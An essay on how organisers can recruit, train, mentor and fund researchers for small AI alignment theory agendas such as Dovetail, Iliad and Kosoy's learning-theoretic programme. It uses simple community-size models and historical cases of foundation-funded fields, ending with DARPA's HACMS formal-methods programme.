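Timaeus started with a mathematician who already led a research group in the subject. Most unpopular agendas have no such person, so their organisers have to find the first researchers a few at a time and teach them material that few universities cover. They also have to decide which skill the agenda lacks and how senior recruits should be, select people who have that skill, match them with mentors and offer them a next step before the programme ends. Dovetail, a remote fellowship in agent foundations, and Iliad, which runs courses and fellowships in London and Berkeley, have both described how they did much of this.

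### The missing skill and where to find it

An organiser can first write down one task that a recruit should be able to do alone after a year, then work out what the recruit must know on the first day. Dovetail's leaders, for example, want theorems about agents and their environments. For its second round, Dovetail (2025) asked applicants to be ready for research in graduate-level mathematics. It required no other knowledge, because "no one is an expert in agent foundations".

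Vanessa Kosoy's learning-theoretic agenda is an attempt to build a mathematical theory of agents that learn, precise enough to prove that a method of aligning them works under stated assumptions. People who want Kosoy as a mentor don't need a degree, but they must already have proved original theorems of some difficulty.

The skills that are scarce may also change as AI improves. The organisers of AFFINE, a month-long seminar on alignment theory in 2026, observed that AI systems had become very good at well-specified technical mathematics. They expected people to contribute most by finding the right questions and stating them clearly. An organiser who agrees should care less about how quickly applicants can prove a given theorem and more about whether they can turn a vague idea into a statement worth proving.

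The best place to look for recruits is the nearest established field, because Myers found that scientists are reluctant to move far from their usual topics. Iliad runs its own conference series, and scheduled its August 2026 course in Berkeley to start straight after the conference there. A short online course is a cheaper way to find out who enjoys the material. In *Announcement*, Gergely and Kōshin offered one on the early mathematics behind agendas like Kosoy's, for people at the level of a university mathematics student. It took four hours a week for six weeks, so anyone who finished had put in about 24 hours before an organiser spent money on them.

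### Senior or junior recruits

A senior mathematician could supervise others within a year or two, and may bring students along. But established scientists are expensive to move, and many can offer only part of their time. A student can work full-time but will need supervision for years.

Alex Altair, who started Dovetail, turned away some applicants because they did not know enough mathematics, and others because they were so advanced that Altair could not have helped them. The second reason matters for a small agenda because the leader's own ability limits whom the programme can teach. The programme can still recruit people its leader cannot teach. At PIBBSS, Adam Shai was already the expert on his own theory and needed an engineer to help with the experiments.

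Iliad expects less formal training for its course than for its three-month fellowship. Iliad says it told one enquirer, who had taken courses in calculus and probability and taught themselves linear algebra and real analysis, that they would probably have got into its April 2026 course. The fellowship is mainly for people who have a relevant doctorate or are working towards one. Iliad and PIBBSS offered between $6,000 and $15,000, depending on seniority, for the six-week pilot residency that preceded the fellowship.

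### Choosing whom to accept

Altair advertised the first Dovetail fellowship in September 2024, with $60,000 from the Long-Term Future Fund. Fourteen people applied. Altair interviewed four, accepted three, and added one person from an earlier project. Applications like this most often fail because the applicant is a poor match for the leader's interests, and Altair also gave that as a reason for rejecting people.

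By 2025 Dovetail had a longer process. Applicants had a 20-minute conversation, then an hour-long interview in which they and the leaders came up with possible projects. They then spent six to ten hours turning one of these ideas into a proposal, and defended it in another hour-long interview. The leaders spent less than two and a half hours interviewing each finalist, and saw how the person approached a problem that nobody had yet stated properly, which is much closer to the real work than an exam would be. Dovetail paid £200 for the proposal, which made it easier for people without savings to take part.

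Applications need to be judged by experts, and an unpopular agenda has few of them. According to *Lessons from a failed ambitious alignment program*, 298 people signed up for a theory programme of up to five weeks, but only about 15 took part. The organiser had promised personal feedback to the first 300 applicants, expecting colleagues to help, but nobody else on the team had the knowledge, communication skills and free time to give it. The study guides were also much harder to write than expected. The programme started two weeks late, and by then most of the people who had signed up were gone. Before advertising widely, a small programme should therefore work out how many applications its experts can read.

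### Believers and curious outsiders

Altair noticed that Dovetail's applicants fell into two fairly distinct groups. Some already belonged in spirit to the agent foundations community around LessWrong, the online forum that hosts much of the discussion of alignment theory. The others seemed to be applying for anything vaguely related to AI, and Altair suspected they had seen the advertisement in a couple of large Slack workspaces. Altair rejected people who were clearly not interested in agent foundations.

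Preferring enthusiasts was sensible because there were only a few places. Enthusiasts have usually read the introductory material and are more likely to persist when results are slow. But Altair did not describe a third group, able mathematicians who had never thought about the agenda and might have found it interesting. If these mathematicians never see the advertisement, the programme can choose only between enthusiasts and people who barely care, and it will choose the enthusiasts.

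A community that grows this way may be slow to notice if its agenda is failing, because its members share the assumptions that outsiders doubt. The organiser may also overestimate how many believers the programme turned into researchers, since some would have found a way to do the work anyway. Fourteen applications are too few to show how common the pattern is, but organisers of any agenda whose main audience is a single forum should expect something like it.

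Kosoy calls the learning-theoretic agenda the last best chance of solving the technical alignment problem, but asks only that applicants be seriously interested in alignment and at least consider it as a career. People who doubt that the agenda will work can therefore still apply. Iliad is more open to outsiders. It announced that it would select people for its autumn 2026 programmes by "estimated mathematical strength". Selecting this way brings in more sceptics, but also more people who may leave for other work.

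An organiser can also ask every applicant for the best objection to the agenda and what result would make them give it up. A few undecided applicants who answer well are worth admitting, even if others seem more committed. If they are more doubtful after three months of serious work, the organiser has learned something important about the agenda at the cost of a few stipends.

Fellows will voice doubts about the agenda only if doing so does not lose them an extension. AFFINE's organisers told participants that nobody would judge them on output, but the participants did not believe it and kept trying to work out what the organisers secretly wanted. A fellow whose next salary depends on the agenda's founder has even more reason to sound convinced, so someone other than the founder should collect fellows' doubts.

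### Teaching a cohort

Iliad accepted 16 of 40 applicants for its April 2026 Intensive in London. Participants worked from ten until six, five days a week, for four weeks. Iliad estimated that this schedule allowed about 6.5 hours of learning a day, close to the limit of what most people can manage. The course had 20 modules, one for each day, or about 130 hours of learning in total.

On the reinforcement learning day, in which a system learns from rewards, students could write programs for simple problems or prove that the standard algorithms eventually find the best strategy. Iliad had the impression that students liked exercises, coding and variety.

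The stipends of $5,000 each cost $80,000 in total. The larger investment was in teaching material, which had around 20 contributors, more than the number of students. An hour spent on a good problem sheet can help hundreds of people, far more than the one or two helped by an hour of supervision. Iliad (2026) then released the exercises and lecture notes so that later cohorts and other teachers could use them. The suggested readings for Fields Academy's *Mathematics for AI Safety*, a graduate course in Toronto, include the Iliad curriculum.

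In Iliad's own short review of the April course, participants liked it overall, recommended it to others and thought it would be hard to find anything similar elsewhere. The quality of the teaching was uneven, and some participants were not convinced by the choice of topics. The review gives no figures for how many went on to do alignment research. Satisfaction is weak evidence, since participants in these programmes are nearly always pleased. AFFINE's participants gave an average of 9.1 out of 10 when asked whether they would recommend it, and MATS reported a rating of 9.4 for a recent cohort.

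One reader was surprised that the curriculum taught a well-known argument without mentioning an objection the reader had published. The argument holds that an agent must act as if it were maximising a single measure of value, because otherwise someone could lead it through a series of trades that leave it worse off. Other parts of the curriculum do include criticism, such as a group discussion of the main objections to interpretability research. Teachers of an unpopular agenda should be especially careful to include objections, since newcomers are unlikely to meet them anywhere else.

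Dovetail's fellows learned without a course, by reading papers together, talking to its leader, Altair, and writing explanations of other people's research. By mid-February 2025 it had paid its four fellows about $24,000 for roughly 1,000 hours of work. They had written four explanatory posts, two posts with small original results and two opinion pieces, but no papers. Altair concluded that it takes about three months to prepare people for research in agent foundations.

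The later advertisements give a preparation time of about six weeks. This may agree with the 1,000-hour estimate, which is 250 hours each when shared among four people, or just over six weeks of full-time work. A ten-week full-time fellowship would then leave about four weeks for research. Iliad's 130 hours of teaching could replace some of the preparation, though only a day or two of its course deals directly with agent foundations.

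Altair thought that projects with experiments were more likely to produce a paper in three months, and also blamed the lack of papers partly on limited skill as a research leader. The choice of problem seems to matter too, because a newcomer who starts from a precise theorem is much more likely to finish something than one who must first decide what the question is. Dovetail's 2025 advertisement suggested improving a published theorem, which proves that any agent able to achieve a wide enough set of goals must contain enough information to reconstruct its environment. Santiago Cifuentes joined that November. According to Dovetail, by the end of January he was due to present an extension of the theorem to agents that act partly at random and cannot see their whole environment.

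### The mentor shortage

After 23 interviews with hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025, MATS concluded that AI safety organisations lack senior researchers who can supervise junior ones. It said AI automation was making this shortage worse by raising the standard human researchers must meet. The shortage affects the whole field, but an unpopular agenda may have only two mentors, compared with the dozens a popular one can draw on.

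Good supervision takes a lot of time. For summer 2026, MATS planned to have 100 mentors for 120 fellows. SPAR, a part-time remote programme, asks its mentors for 2 to 10 hours a week. At Dovetail, Altair could not keep up with the technical details of four fellows' projects, even after assigning them. All four had chosen different topics, and Altair later thought that some would have been just as happy to share one.

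Suppose an agenda has four mentors and each takes two newcomers a year. If a quarter of those eight newcomers stay, the agenda gains two lasting researchers a year. The community's growth rate then depends on how soon those researchers can supervise others. SPAR usually looks for mentors with as much research experience as a late-stage doctoral student or someone who has been through MATS. A recruit who arrives with a doctorate might be ready to supervise after two years, and an undergraduate after five. If no mentor leaves, and new mentors take on as many people as the old ones, the numbers grow as follows.

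| Start of year | Mentors, if newcomers need two years | Mentors, if newcomers need five years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 4 |
| 2 | 4 | 4 |
| 3 | 6 | 4 |
| 4 | 8 | 4 |
| 5 | 11 | 4 |
| 6 | 15 | 6 |

With junior recruits, the agenda gains only two mentors in five years. If two of the original four leave in that time, it has no more mentors than it started with. These figures are invented, and senior recruits may be less likely to stay, which would reduce the advantage of recruiting them. But junior recruits take so long to become mentors that an organiser with very few mentors should give most of the first places to people who could soon supervise others. Shai, who went on to take trainees of his own, is an encouraging example.

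Kosoy's agenda has even fewer researchers. The Computational Rational Agents Laboratory (CORAL), which works on it, consists of Kosoy and Alex Appel. At the MATS ratio, they could together supervise two or three newcomers at a time. Kosoy believes the agenda has many problems that more people could work on in parallel, so a lack of ideas is not limiting its growth.

Kosoy has used other organisations' programmes to find those people, mentoring at MATS and AFFINE and offering to mentor fellows in the summer 2026 PIBBSS fellowship. PIBBSS could then handle the stipends, housing and first stages of selection, which a laboratory of two would struggle to do. Fellows had to choose from Kosoy's list of projects. In a typical project, they would write a fuller and more rigorous account of an idea that Kosoy or others had only sketched, and perhaps prove some basic results about it. This is a good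 use of a scarce mentor, because Kosoy already knows roughly what a correct answer looks like, and the next newcomer gets something clearer to read.

AFFINE tried to manage with fewer mentors by having its 30 participants teach each other. Participants used an app to show which topics they were willing to explain, and the organisers say that participants gained most of their expertise this way. Peer teaching works well for material that one of the participants already understands, but it is less useful for judging whether a new research idea is good. AFFINE still had 19 mentors, some of whom came for only part of the month.

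### Offering a next step

Newcomers who have just learned enough to be useful also need an income. At MATS, about three-quarters of fellows continue in a paid extension of 6 to 12 months. According to Pivotal Research's *AI Safety Research Fellow / Senior Research Fellow* (2025), 70% of the fellows in Pivotal's latest cohort who applied for an extension received funding for up to six months. The two figures are not directly comparable, because Pivotal's excludes fellows who did not apply.

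Iliad's fellows are supposed to finish with a detailed research proposal (Ogar, 2026, *Iliad Fellowships in Applied Mathematics for AI Safety*), and Iliad helps them seek another 6 to 24 months of funding from philanthropic donors (Effective Altruism Opportunities Board, *Iliad Fellowship*). Writing a proposal makes fellows think beyond the first three months, but donors decide whether to fund it, so this is a weaker offer than an extension the programme has already funded. Iliad may also find it harder to help fellows get funding as their numbers rise. It added three more fellowship cohorts to start before the end of the year, citing short timelines and the number and quality of its applicants (Iliad, 2026), and all of their fellows will be looking for money within a few months of each other.

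Kosoy could offer exceptional PIBBSS fellows a paid research fellowship at CORAL only if there was money for it. *Mathematical theory of bounded learning agents* was Kosoy's Manifund request for funding to hire a third researcher for about a year, and it raised nothing. CORAL had spent about $400,000 in the previous year, from five sources, including ARIA, whose project with Kosoy has now closed. Kosoy listed three likely causes of failure, the first two being failure to find a suitable researcher and hiring one who wasn't skilled enough. A summer of joint work reduces both risks, but it helps the agenda much less if the best fellow then has to take a job elsewhere.

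Dovetail treated its 2025 fellowship as an extended work trial and planned to keep some fellows for a year. In 2026 the full-time pay rate rose from £36,000 to £62,400 a year. But Dovetail (2026) could promise an extension only if it found more funding, and its existing grant required fellows to finish by mid-August. In a ten-week programme, an organiser who wants to give a fellow three weeks' notice of an extension has to decide by the seventh week. If the first six weeks are spent on preparation, the organiser will have only about a week of research to judge.

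## Setting the budget and the number of researchers

An organiser who can recruit and train one cohort still has to decide how large each cohort should be and estimate how much the community will cost once it exists. A simple model helps with both.

### A model of a research community

Suppose that c people take part in a programme each year. Their retention after one year is r, and the departure rate a is the share of established researchers who leave the agenda each year. The community gains c × r people a year and loses a times its own size. It stops growing when the two are equal:

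size of the community = c × r ÷ a

For example, if the programme takes 20 participants a year and 30% of them stay, it adds six researchers a year. If 15% of the community leaves each year, its size will level off at 40, when departures also reach six a year. Starting from zero, it would reach 20 people in a little over four years and about 32 after ten. If the programme stopped and nobody else recruited, the community would start to shrink.

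This table shows where the community would settle with the same 20 participants a year. All the rates are illustrative.

| Retention | 7.5% leave each year | 15% leave each year | 30% leave each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 27 | 13 | 7 |
| 20% | 53 | 27 | 13 |
| 30% | 80 | 40 | 20 |
| 50% | 133 | 67 | 33 |

Raising retention from 10% to 30% adds as many researchers to the community as tripling the number of participants, and usually costs far less. But an organiser has to guess the retention rate at first, because programmes like PIBBSS have not published long-term figures.

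The evidence on departures is better, though none of it is about AI safety. *Quantifying attrition in science* (Kwiek and Szymula, 2024) followed 142,776 scientists in 38 countries who first published in 2000. About a third stopped publishing within five years and about half within ten, or roughly 7% or 8% a year. These people left science altogether, which is harder than leaving a single field. The Scientist's *Scientists Don’t Stay for Long in Their Jobs Anymore* describes a study of more than 100,000 researchers in astronomy, ecology and robotics. Half of recent entrants left their field within five years, or about 13% a year. Among those who entered in the 1960s, it took 35 years for half to leave.

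Both studies count scientists from their first paper, so they include people who publish once and never again. The model already removes most of those people through the retention rate, which suggests that 15% is too high for established researchers. But an AI safety researcher can change agendas more easily than an astronomer can leave astronomy. The assumed 15% is plausible, but the true rate could easily be half or double that.

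*Population modeling of the emergence and development of scientific fields* (Bettencourt, Kaiser and colleagues, 2008) uses a more detailed model, adapted from the study of epidemics. It divides scientists into those who might take up a topic, those learning it, those publishing on it and those who have stopped. The researchers fitted the model to the number of authors in six fields over time. In the fitted model, learning took between 1.4 and 5 years, and people then remained active for between about six months (cosmic strings) and ten years (carbon nanotubes).

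A departure rate of 15% means an average stay of nearly seven years, towards the long end of that range. If researchers stayed for only two years on average, the same programme would support a community of 12. Bettencourt and colleagues inferred these periods from the growth of each field, not by following individuals, so the figures are rough.

Their model also lets active researchers recruit others, which the simple formula leaves out. Suppose members recruit new researchers equal to 5% of the community's size each year. The net annual loss then falls from 15% to 10%, and the community settles at 60 researchers instead of 40. Other models, including one in *Knowledge epidemics and population dynamics models for describing idea diffusion* (2012), also allow scientists to move between subfields, but an organiser would need much more data to use them.

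### The fellowship costs less than the community

PIBBSS estimates that its fellowship costs about $30,000 per fellow, so 20 fellows a year would cost $600,000. If employing a researcher costs an illustrative $100,000 a year, including overheads, the eventual community of 40 people would cost $4 million a year, almost seven times as much as the fellowship that produced them.

The number of participants makes no difference to this ratio:

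yearly cost of the community ÷ yearly cost of the fellowship = (r × cost of employing a researcher) ÷ (a × cost of a fellow)

The fellowship's share of the total cost therefore falls as it succeeds in retaining more people. With 50% retention, the community grows to 67 people and costs $6.7 million a year, while the fellowship still costs $600,000. The fellowship would cost more than the community only if retention fell below 4.5%, which is less than one fellow per cohort of 20.

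The problem is easy to miss at the start because there are only six researchers to employ after the first cohort, and they cost $600,000, the same as the fellowship. After five years there are about 22, costing $2.2 million. All of them need funding, although universities, companies and other funders may pay for many.

If a single funder has to pay for everything with $2 million a year, then on the same assumptions it can afford about nine fellows a year and a community of about 17. Admitting 20 fellows a year would use up money the funder will later need for salaries, and would train people for posts that do not exist.

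### What a year of research costs

The table below gives the amounts from the real cases in US dollars per full-time person per year, assuming $1.30 to the pound. It lists ARIA's theory awards per project because the number of staff on each is not public.

| Case | Approximate cost | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|
| Dovetail's first fellowship | $50,000 | Pay only, at about $24 an hour for 2,080 hours |
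| PIBBSS affiliate | $100,000 | PIBBSS's later estimate of $50,000 for six months, doubled |
| PIBBSS fellow | $120,000 | The $30,000 for three months, multiplied by four |
| ARIA theory project | $207,000 per project | Average for the first year, if ARIA spent the maximum it had announced |
| Timaeus in 2025 | $210,000 to $310,000 | The organisation's whole funding for the year, divided among 8 to 12 staff |
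| Resolution | $600,000 (illustrative) | The $108 million base grant, if it paid for 60 staff for three years |
| ARIA cybersecurity project | $700,000 to $2.1 million | An average award divided among two to four technical staff for 10 to 15 months, including a great deal of computing |

The highest cost, for ARIA's engineers, is about 40 times the lowest, for Dovetail's fellows, but the figures cover different expenses and can't be compared as pay. Dovetail's figure leaves out the leader's time, while Timaeus's covers everything the organisation does. Universities may pay some of the costs of ARIA's theorists. Experience also varied, from people learning a subject to people who had worked in it for decades. Resolution has not said how long its grant should last, so its figure depends heavily on the length assumed.

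An organiser may need to budget more than three times the cost of stipends. PIBBSS's winter 2026 fellows each receive about $9,000 in stipends, less than a third of the total cost per fellow if that is still near $30,000. The rest has to cover housing, flights, two retreats, the organisers' salaries and other expenses.

A funder can start with something smaller than a full programme. ARIA's *Funding* page puts programmes at £10 million to £100 million, but ARIA also offers "opportunity seeds" of up to £500,000 for a single project. At the illustrative $100,000 a year per researcher, £500,000 would pay three researchers for a little over two years.

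### How small a community can be

Three people may be enough to form a group. The sociologist Nicholas Mullins studied the phage group, which used viruses that infect bacteria to investigate heredity and helped to found molecular biology. In *The development of a scientific specialty* (1972), he drew on the group's history to propose that a new specialty develops in four stages, which Harvey (2012) describes in *Social Research Glossary*. First, people work on similar problems with little contact. Second, pairs and trios begin to exchange ideas and write papers together. Third, they form a cluster, normally of at least three researchers with doctorates and some graduate students, who reinforce one another's interest. Fourth, the work becomes an established specialty with its own training and jobs.

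Max Delbrück, one of the phage group's leaders, realised in the early 1940s that universities would not supply enough students soon enough. He and his colleagues started a summer course at Cold Spring Harbor in New York to recruit and train more. Over 40% of the group were physicists. Most of the earliest members left, but in terms of the model, the group survived its high departure rate because it had a steady supply of newcomers.

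Mullins's account is weak evidence for a minimum size because he began with a group that succeeded. Harvey points out that people identified it as a group only in retrospect. Mullins himself thought that most groups fail. Three researchers may be the minimum for a cluster, but many groups of three have presumably failed.

The physicists Ralph Kenna and Bertrand Berche looked for a minimum size for research groups in *Critical mass and the dependency of research quality on group size* (2010). They compared the number of researchers in each group with the grades that experts gave participating university departments in the British government's 2008 research assessment. They reasoned that colleagues improve one another's work, and that the number of possible pairs grows faster than the group. Doubling a group from six people to 12 raises the number of pairs from 15 to 66. Eventually a group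 becomes too large for everyone to work with everyone else, and it splits into smaller ones.

The grades fitted this idea. In applied mathematics, quality rose with group size up to about 12 or 13 people, and much more slowly after that. Kenna and Berche defined critical mass as half of that turning point, which gave 6.2 people for applied mathematics (from 45 groups) and 12.7 for physics (from 42). In *Statistics of statisticians*, Kenna and Berche (2011) estimated a critical mass of nine, give or take three, for statistics and operational research. In *Academic research groups*, Berche, Holovatch and colleagues (2015) found no turning point for pure mathematics and concluded that it must be at four people or fewer, which would put critical mass at two at most.

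Kenna and Berche wrote that groups below critical mass risk extinction, but they did not measure how long groups survived. Their formula shows that, among groups above critical mass, an extra researcher would improve a discipline more in a medium-sized group than in a large one. Berche and colleagues stressed that quality does not jump at the threshold. The groups they studied were university departments in established subjects, with journals, students and colleagues elsewhere, which a new agenda may lack.

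The results are still useful for deciding where to put people. Forty researchers could form six groups of six or seven, close to critical mass for applied mathematics, but if they were spread across 40 universities, none would have a colleague nearby working on the same agenda. Resolution says it wants a "critical mass" of researchers across several areas. If it divided its planned 40 to 80 staff equally among its six initial areas, each would have 7 to 13, though many of them will not be researchers.

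A field needs more people than a single group does, because its groups have to exchange ideas. Bettencourt and Kaiser (2015), in *Formation of Scientific Fields as a Universal Topological Transition*, studied the co-authorship networks of nine fields. A young field consists of small, separate clusters of co-authors. These join as members of different clusters write papers together, until a chain of co-authors connects nearly everyone.

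The number of authors in a field when it joined up varied enormously, with 18 in research on H5N1 bird flu and 6,285 in sustainability science. Five of the nine fields had between 61 and 228, including cosmological inflation with 114 and quantum computing with 171. Bettencourt and Kaiser's nine fields had all grown successfully, so they do not show how many others stopped at a similar size.

*Scientific discovery and topological transitions in collaboration networks*, an earlier study by Bettencourt, Kaiser and Kaur, followed eight fields from their beginnings. In nearly all of them, the number of collaboration links grew faster than the number of authors. Typically, when the number of authors doubled, the number of links grew about 2.3 times. In cold fusion, whose central claim other physicists could not reproduce, the number of links grew only in proportion to the number of authors.

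These totals include people who had already stopped publishing, so they aren't directly comparable with the 40 active researchers in the example. The programme would need 19 years to produce as many authors as cosmological inflation had if only the six participants who stay each year publish on the agenda, or about six years if all 20 of each year's participants do. They would also have to write papers with people from other groups, because a single-author paper adds no links.

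Citron and Way tested the pattern on more topics in *Network assembly of scientific communities of varying size and specificity* (2018). They used software to sort 189,000 physics papers into 50 topics by the words in their titles and abstracts. The physicists formed a dense, connected network in 22 topics and a looser one in 17, while nine topics showed little sign of any network. A topic could be well established without showing a dense network, partly because some kinds of physicist collaborate less and partly because the collection was missing many experimental papers.

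Citron and Way then removed the link between two authors if they had not worked together again within a set time. With a limit of two or five years, many networks joined up far more slowly or not at all. The quantum computing network hardly changed with a five-year limit, because its researchers kept renewing their collaborations. The study did not look at grants, but it suggests that funding people to work together for a year and then letting them scatter is risky.

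### Too little money and too much

A shortage of money makes researchers leave sooner. If the departure rate in the example rose from 15% to 30%, the community would settle at 20 people instead of 40. How a funder divides a small budget also matters. The Long-Term Future Fund's average grant was a little over $40,000, which pays one researcher for about five months at $100,000 a year. With $240,000, a funder could support six people working alone for that long, or one group of three for almost ten months. The group has a better chance of finishing something, and its members can check one another's work.

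Even a successful field can run short of money. Stanley Prusiner won a Nobel Prize in 1997 for discovering prions, the misfolded proteins that cause mad cow disease and similar illnesses. But according to Bettencourt and colleagues, prion research was underfunded by the late 1990s and showed signs of slowing down. They did not measure how much of the slowdown came from the lack of money. Many fields grow more slowly as they mature, and public alarm about mad cow disease had earlier helped to raise interest in prions.

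Once a programme has funded the good proposals, any extra money can go only to weaker ones or to people with little interest in the agenda. Suppose the organiser in the example doubles the intake to 40, and retention falls from 30% to 15% as a result. The community still settles at 40 people, but the fellowship costs $1.2 million a year instead of $600,000.

Generous funding also encourages researchers to describe their existing work in new terms. Nanotechnology is a likely example. Bettencourt and Kaiser counted almost 334,000 authors in the field between 1990 and 2010, and Bettencourt and colleagues thought intense funding and publicity might help explain the rapid growth in publications. Their model of carbon nanotube research begins with about 500 people who were almost ready to contribute, because many had been studying similar forms of carbon. Bettencourt and colleagues also cite a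 2004 chapter by Cyrus Mody called *How probe microscopists became nanotechnologists*. Some of these researchers surely did new work, and their older skills were useful to the field, but a count of authors doesn't show how many only relabelled their existing research.

An AI safety organiser could easily make the same mistake with recruits like ARIA's theorists, most of whom barely had to change their research. Before approving a grant, an organiser can compare the proposal with the applicant's last few papers and ask which parts the applicant would do without the money. If the applicant would do nearly all of it anyway, the grant may still buy useful results, but the organiser should leave that person out when estimating c × r.

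## Deciding how long to fund

An organiser whose community of 40 researchers costs $4 million a year also has to decide how many years of funding to promise. Three months can introduce someone to an agenda, but turning a beginner into a professor with students may take more than ten years.

### How long each stage takes

Dovetail estimates that a newcomer needs about three months to prepare for research in agent foundations. A first substantial result usually takes another one to two years. *Network analysis to evaluate the impact of research funding* (Hicks, Coil and colleagues, 2019) found that publications lagged two to three years behind the research that the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation funded on microbes in buildings. A doctorate takes three to five years, and a permanent university post often comes at least five years after that.

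Most research grants are about as long as a doctorate or a little shorter. In 2016 the average grant lasted two years and eleven months at the European Commission and four years and seven months at the UK's Medical Research Council, according to *Resource allocation for biomedical research*, but the NIH's average was six years and ten months. *Science policies*, a survey by evolutionary biologists, found that most funding covers projects of two to four years, probably because funders match it to doctoral and postdoctoral posts.

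| Stage | Time it takes | Funding of a similar length |
|---|---|---|
| Learning the agenda | Up to about three months | PIBBSS and Iliad fellowships |
| First substantial result | One to two years more | MATS extensions (6 to 12 months), ARIA's cybersecurity awards (10 to 15 months), PrincInt's two-year posts |
| Doctorate | Three to five years | An ordinary research grant, or an ARIA director's term of three years with a possible two more |
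| Permanent university post | Often five years or more after the doctorate | Very little |

A programme also loses time at the start. A student who began a four-year doctorate in October 2024, six months after ARIA's first Safeguarded AI call, would finish in October 2028, probably after the programme had ended. If another programme spends its first year choosing supervisors and then admits students in each of the next three years, the last group will finish at the end of the seventh year. A director who served ARIA's maximum of five years would see only the first group graduate.

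### How long earlier funders stayed

In *Some Case Studies in Early Field Growth* (2017), Luke Muehlhauser studied the history of several young fields for Open Philanthropy, mainly to learn how a funder might build up research on the risks of advanced AI. He concluded that the obvious methods, such as workshops, fellowships and professorships, often work. In most of the fields below, the funder continued its support for at least ten years. Sums are not adjusted for inflation.

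| Field | Main early funder | Years | Money | What came next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Molecular biology | Rockefeller Foundation | 1933–1951 | About $90 million, counting grants up to 1959 | Governments and companies paid for it on a larger scale |
| Bioethics | Several foundations and a US government agency | Late 1960s and 1970s | $10–20 million | Medical schools made courses compulsory |
| Behavioural economics | Sloan Foundation, then Russell Sage Foundation | From 1983 | $8.3 million from Russell Sage in about 25 years | Russell Sage still funds it |
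| Rice biotechnology | Rockefeller Foundation | 1984–2000 | Total not published in the foundation's history | An Asian research network and national programmes continued the work |
| Microbiology of buildings | Sloan Foundation | 15 years from 2004 | $51 million | The US government funded a large research centre in 2022 |
| Cyber policy | Hewlett Foundation | 2014–2023 | $163.6 million | University programmes looked secure, think tanks less so |

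Warren Weaver, a mathematician who joined the Rockefeller Foundation in 1932, wanted to apply the methods of physics and chemistry to biology. *Warren Weaver* (Rees, 1987) recounts that 18 people who had worked on some aspect of molecular biology won Nobel prizes between 1954 and 1965, and that 15 of them had received Rockefeller money, on average more than 19 years before the prize. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the foundation provided a large share of American research funding in 1932 and would have reached many able scientists anyway. Max Delbrück of the phage group gave more specific testimony, telling Weaver that he could hardly have made his contributions to biology without the foundation's encouragement in 1937 and its support until the mid-1940s. He needed about eight years of support, far longer than any AI safety fellowship lasts.

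Weaver also planned the foundation's exit. By the 1950s, according to the Rockefeller Archive Center, government and industry had begun to fund molecular biology on a larger scale, and he turned the foundation to agriculture. The foundation later planned its rice programme to last 10 to 15 years, and the programme ran for about 16. It produced a DNA map of rice by 1988, then spent much of the 1990s training researchers in countries that depend on the crop. More than 700 scientists took part. Before leaving, the foundation approached national agencies that might take over the costs, and an organiser with a much smaller budget can do the same.

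Behavioural economics, which uses psychology to explain economic decisions, cost very little. Eric Wanner of the Sloan Foundation asked the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky how a foundation could help. Kahneman replied that nobody could honestly spend much money on the project, and that Wanner should support economists willing to listen to psychologists. Sloan's first grant, in 1983, therefore paid for the economist Richard Thaler to spend a year with Kahneman, according to the Russell Sage Foundation's history of the programme. Three years later, leading finance economists ridiculed the new work at a conference in Chicago. A funder with a three-year limit would have been deciding at about that time whether to continue, with little to show except hostile reviews.

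Wanner instead became president of Russell Sage and continued the programme there. In 1994 the foundation started a two-week summer school for about 30 graduate students and junior academics, some of whom became leaders in the field. Russell Sage's $8.3 million is about $330,000 a year, less than four researchers would cost at the $100,000 each used earlier. The foundation still offers project funding, a summer institute and small grants for doctoral students, so nobody knows how the field would have managed if the foundation had stopped funding it.

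Sloan's work on buildings shows how misleading the early years can be. The foundation made its first research awards in 2004, but the first papers didn't appear until 2008, so a review after five years would have found almost no papers. Most of the growth came after 2011, and publications peaked in 2016. Hicks and colleagues later compared the funded researchers with 698 other authors who published often in the same journals. The funded researchers' network of co-authors had become more closely connected. That is a good sign, although the grants paid people to collaborate, and Hicks and colleagues worked at a university that had received seven of the awards.

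Sloan wanted the community to outlast the programme and attract federal money. In 2017 it gave a final $1 million to a centre at the University of Oregon, partly to help it find lasting income. Five years later, the US National Science Foundation awarded $26 million over five years, renewable for another five, for a centre on microbes in buildings (Work in Mind, *US researchers to investigate built environment microbial communities to support healthier buildings*, 2022). This is what Sloan had hoped for, but the Covid pandemic had also made healthy buildings a more urgent subject.

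The Hewlett Foundation spent far more on cyber policy, a field in which people with technical knowledge advise on matters such as encryption and surveillance. It began with $15 million each for MIT, Stanford and Berkeley, and always planned to stop funding the field. Informing Change's *Hewlett Cyber Initiative Summative Evaluation* (2023) found that many interviewees were confident the university programmes would survive, but it was unclear whether the think tanks had enough money to do so. Some interviewees thought Hewlett's large early grants had discouraged other funders, who may have assumed the field did not need their money. Hewlett commissioned the evaluation before its funding ended, so the views on survival were predictions, many from people it had funded.

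Bioethics moved faster. In 1972 none of the 94 American medical schools that answered a survey required a course in medical ethics, but by 1984, 84% of schools did. Muehlhauser thought the funders had been lucky because doctors had neglected the subject just as research scandals and new treatments such as heart transplants created demand for it. Funders of an unpopular agenda can't count on similar demand.

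Philanthropists have supported molecular nanotechnology for decades, but it has not become an established field. In the 1980s Eric Drexler proposed building almost anything from individual atoms with tiny machines called assemblers. The work never attracted much scientific attention, and the US government's National Nanotechnology Initiative largely excluded Drexler and funded more feasible chemistry and materials science.

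The simplest explanation is that assemblers may not be feasible. Muehlhauser also noticed that advocates had sought publicity before doing much technical work and had disparaged the chemists they needed to recruit, though he was unsure how much this mattered. More years of funding would not have solved either problem. The successful cases may make patience look better than it is, because historians write less about funders who waited 15 years without success.

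### HACMS, the closest technical precedent

High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS) was a DARPA programme that ran for four and a half years in the 2010s. To protect vehicles from hackers, its researchers used formal methods, which are mathematical techniques for proving that software does what its designers specified. Kathleen Fisher worked on it before she led ARIA.

*The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017) describes how DARPA divided the work into three 18-month phases. A "Red Team" of professional hackers attacked the vehicles before the work began and again in each phase, with full access to the source code. In the first test they took control of a small quadcopter in flight. The researchers then rewrote about 80,000 of its 100,000 lines of code, according to DARPA's *HACMS*. They proved, among other things, that the quadcopter would ignore any message without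 valid credentials. The Red Team returned after 16 months, spent six weeks on the new version and failed to break in.

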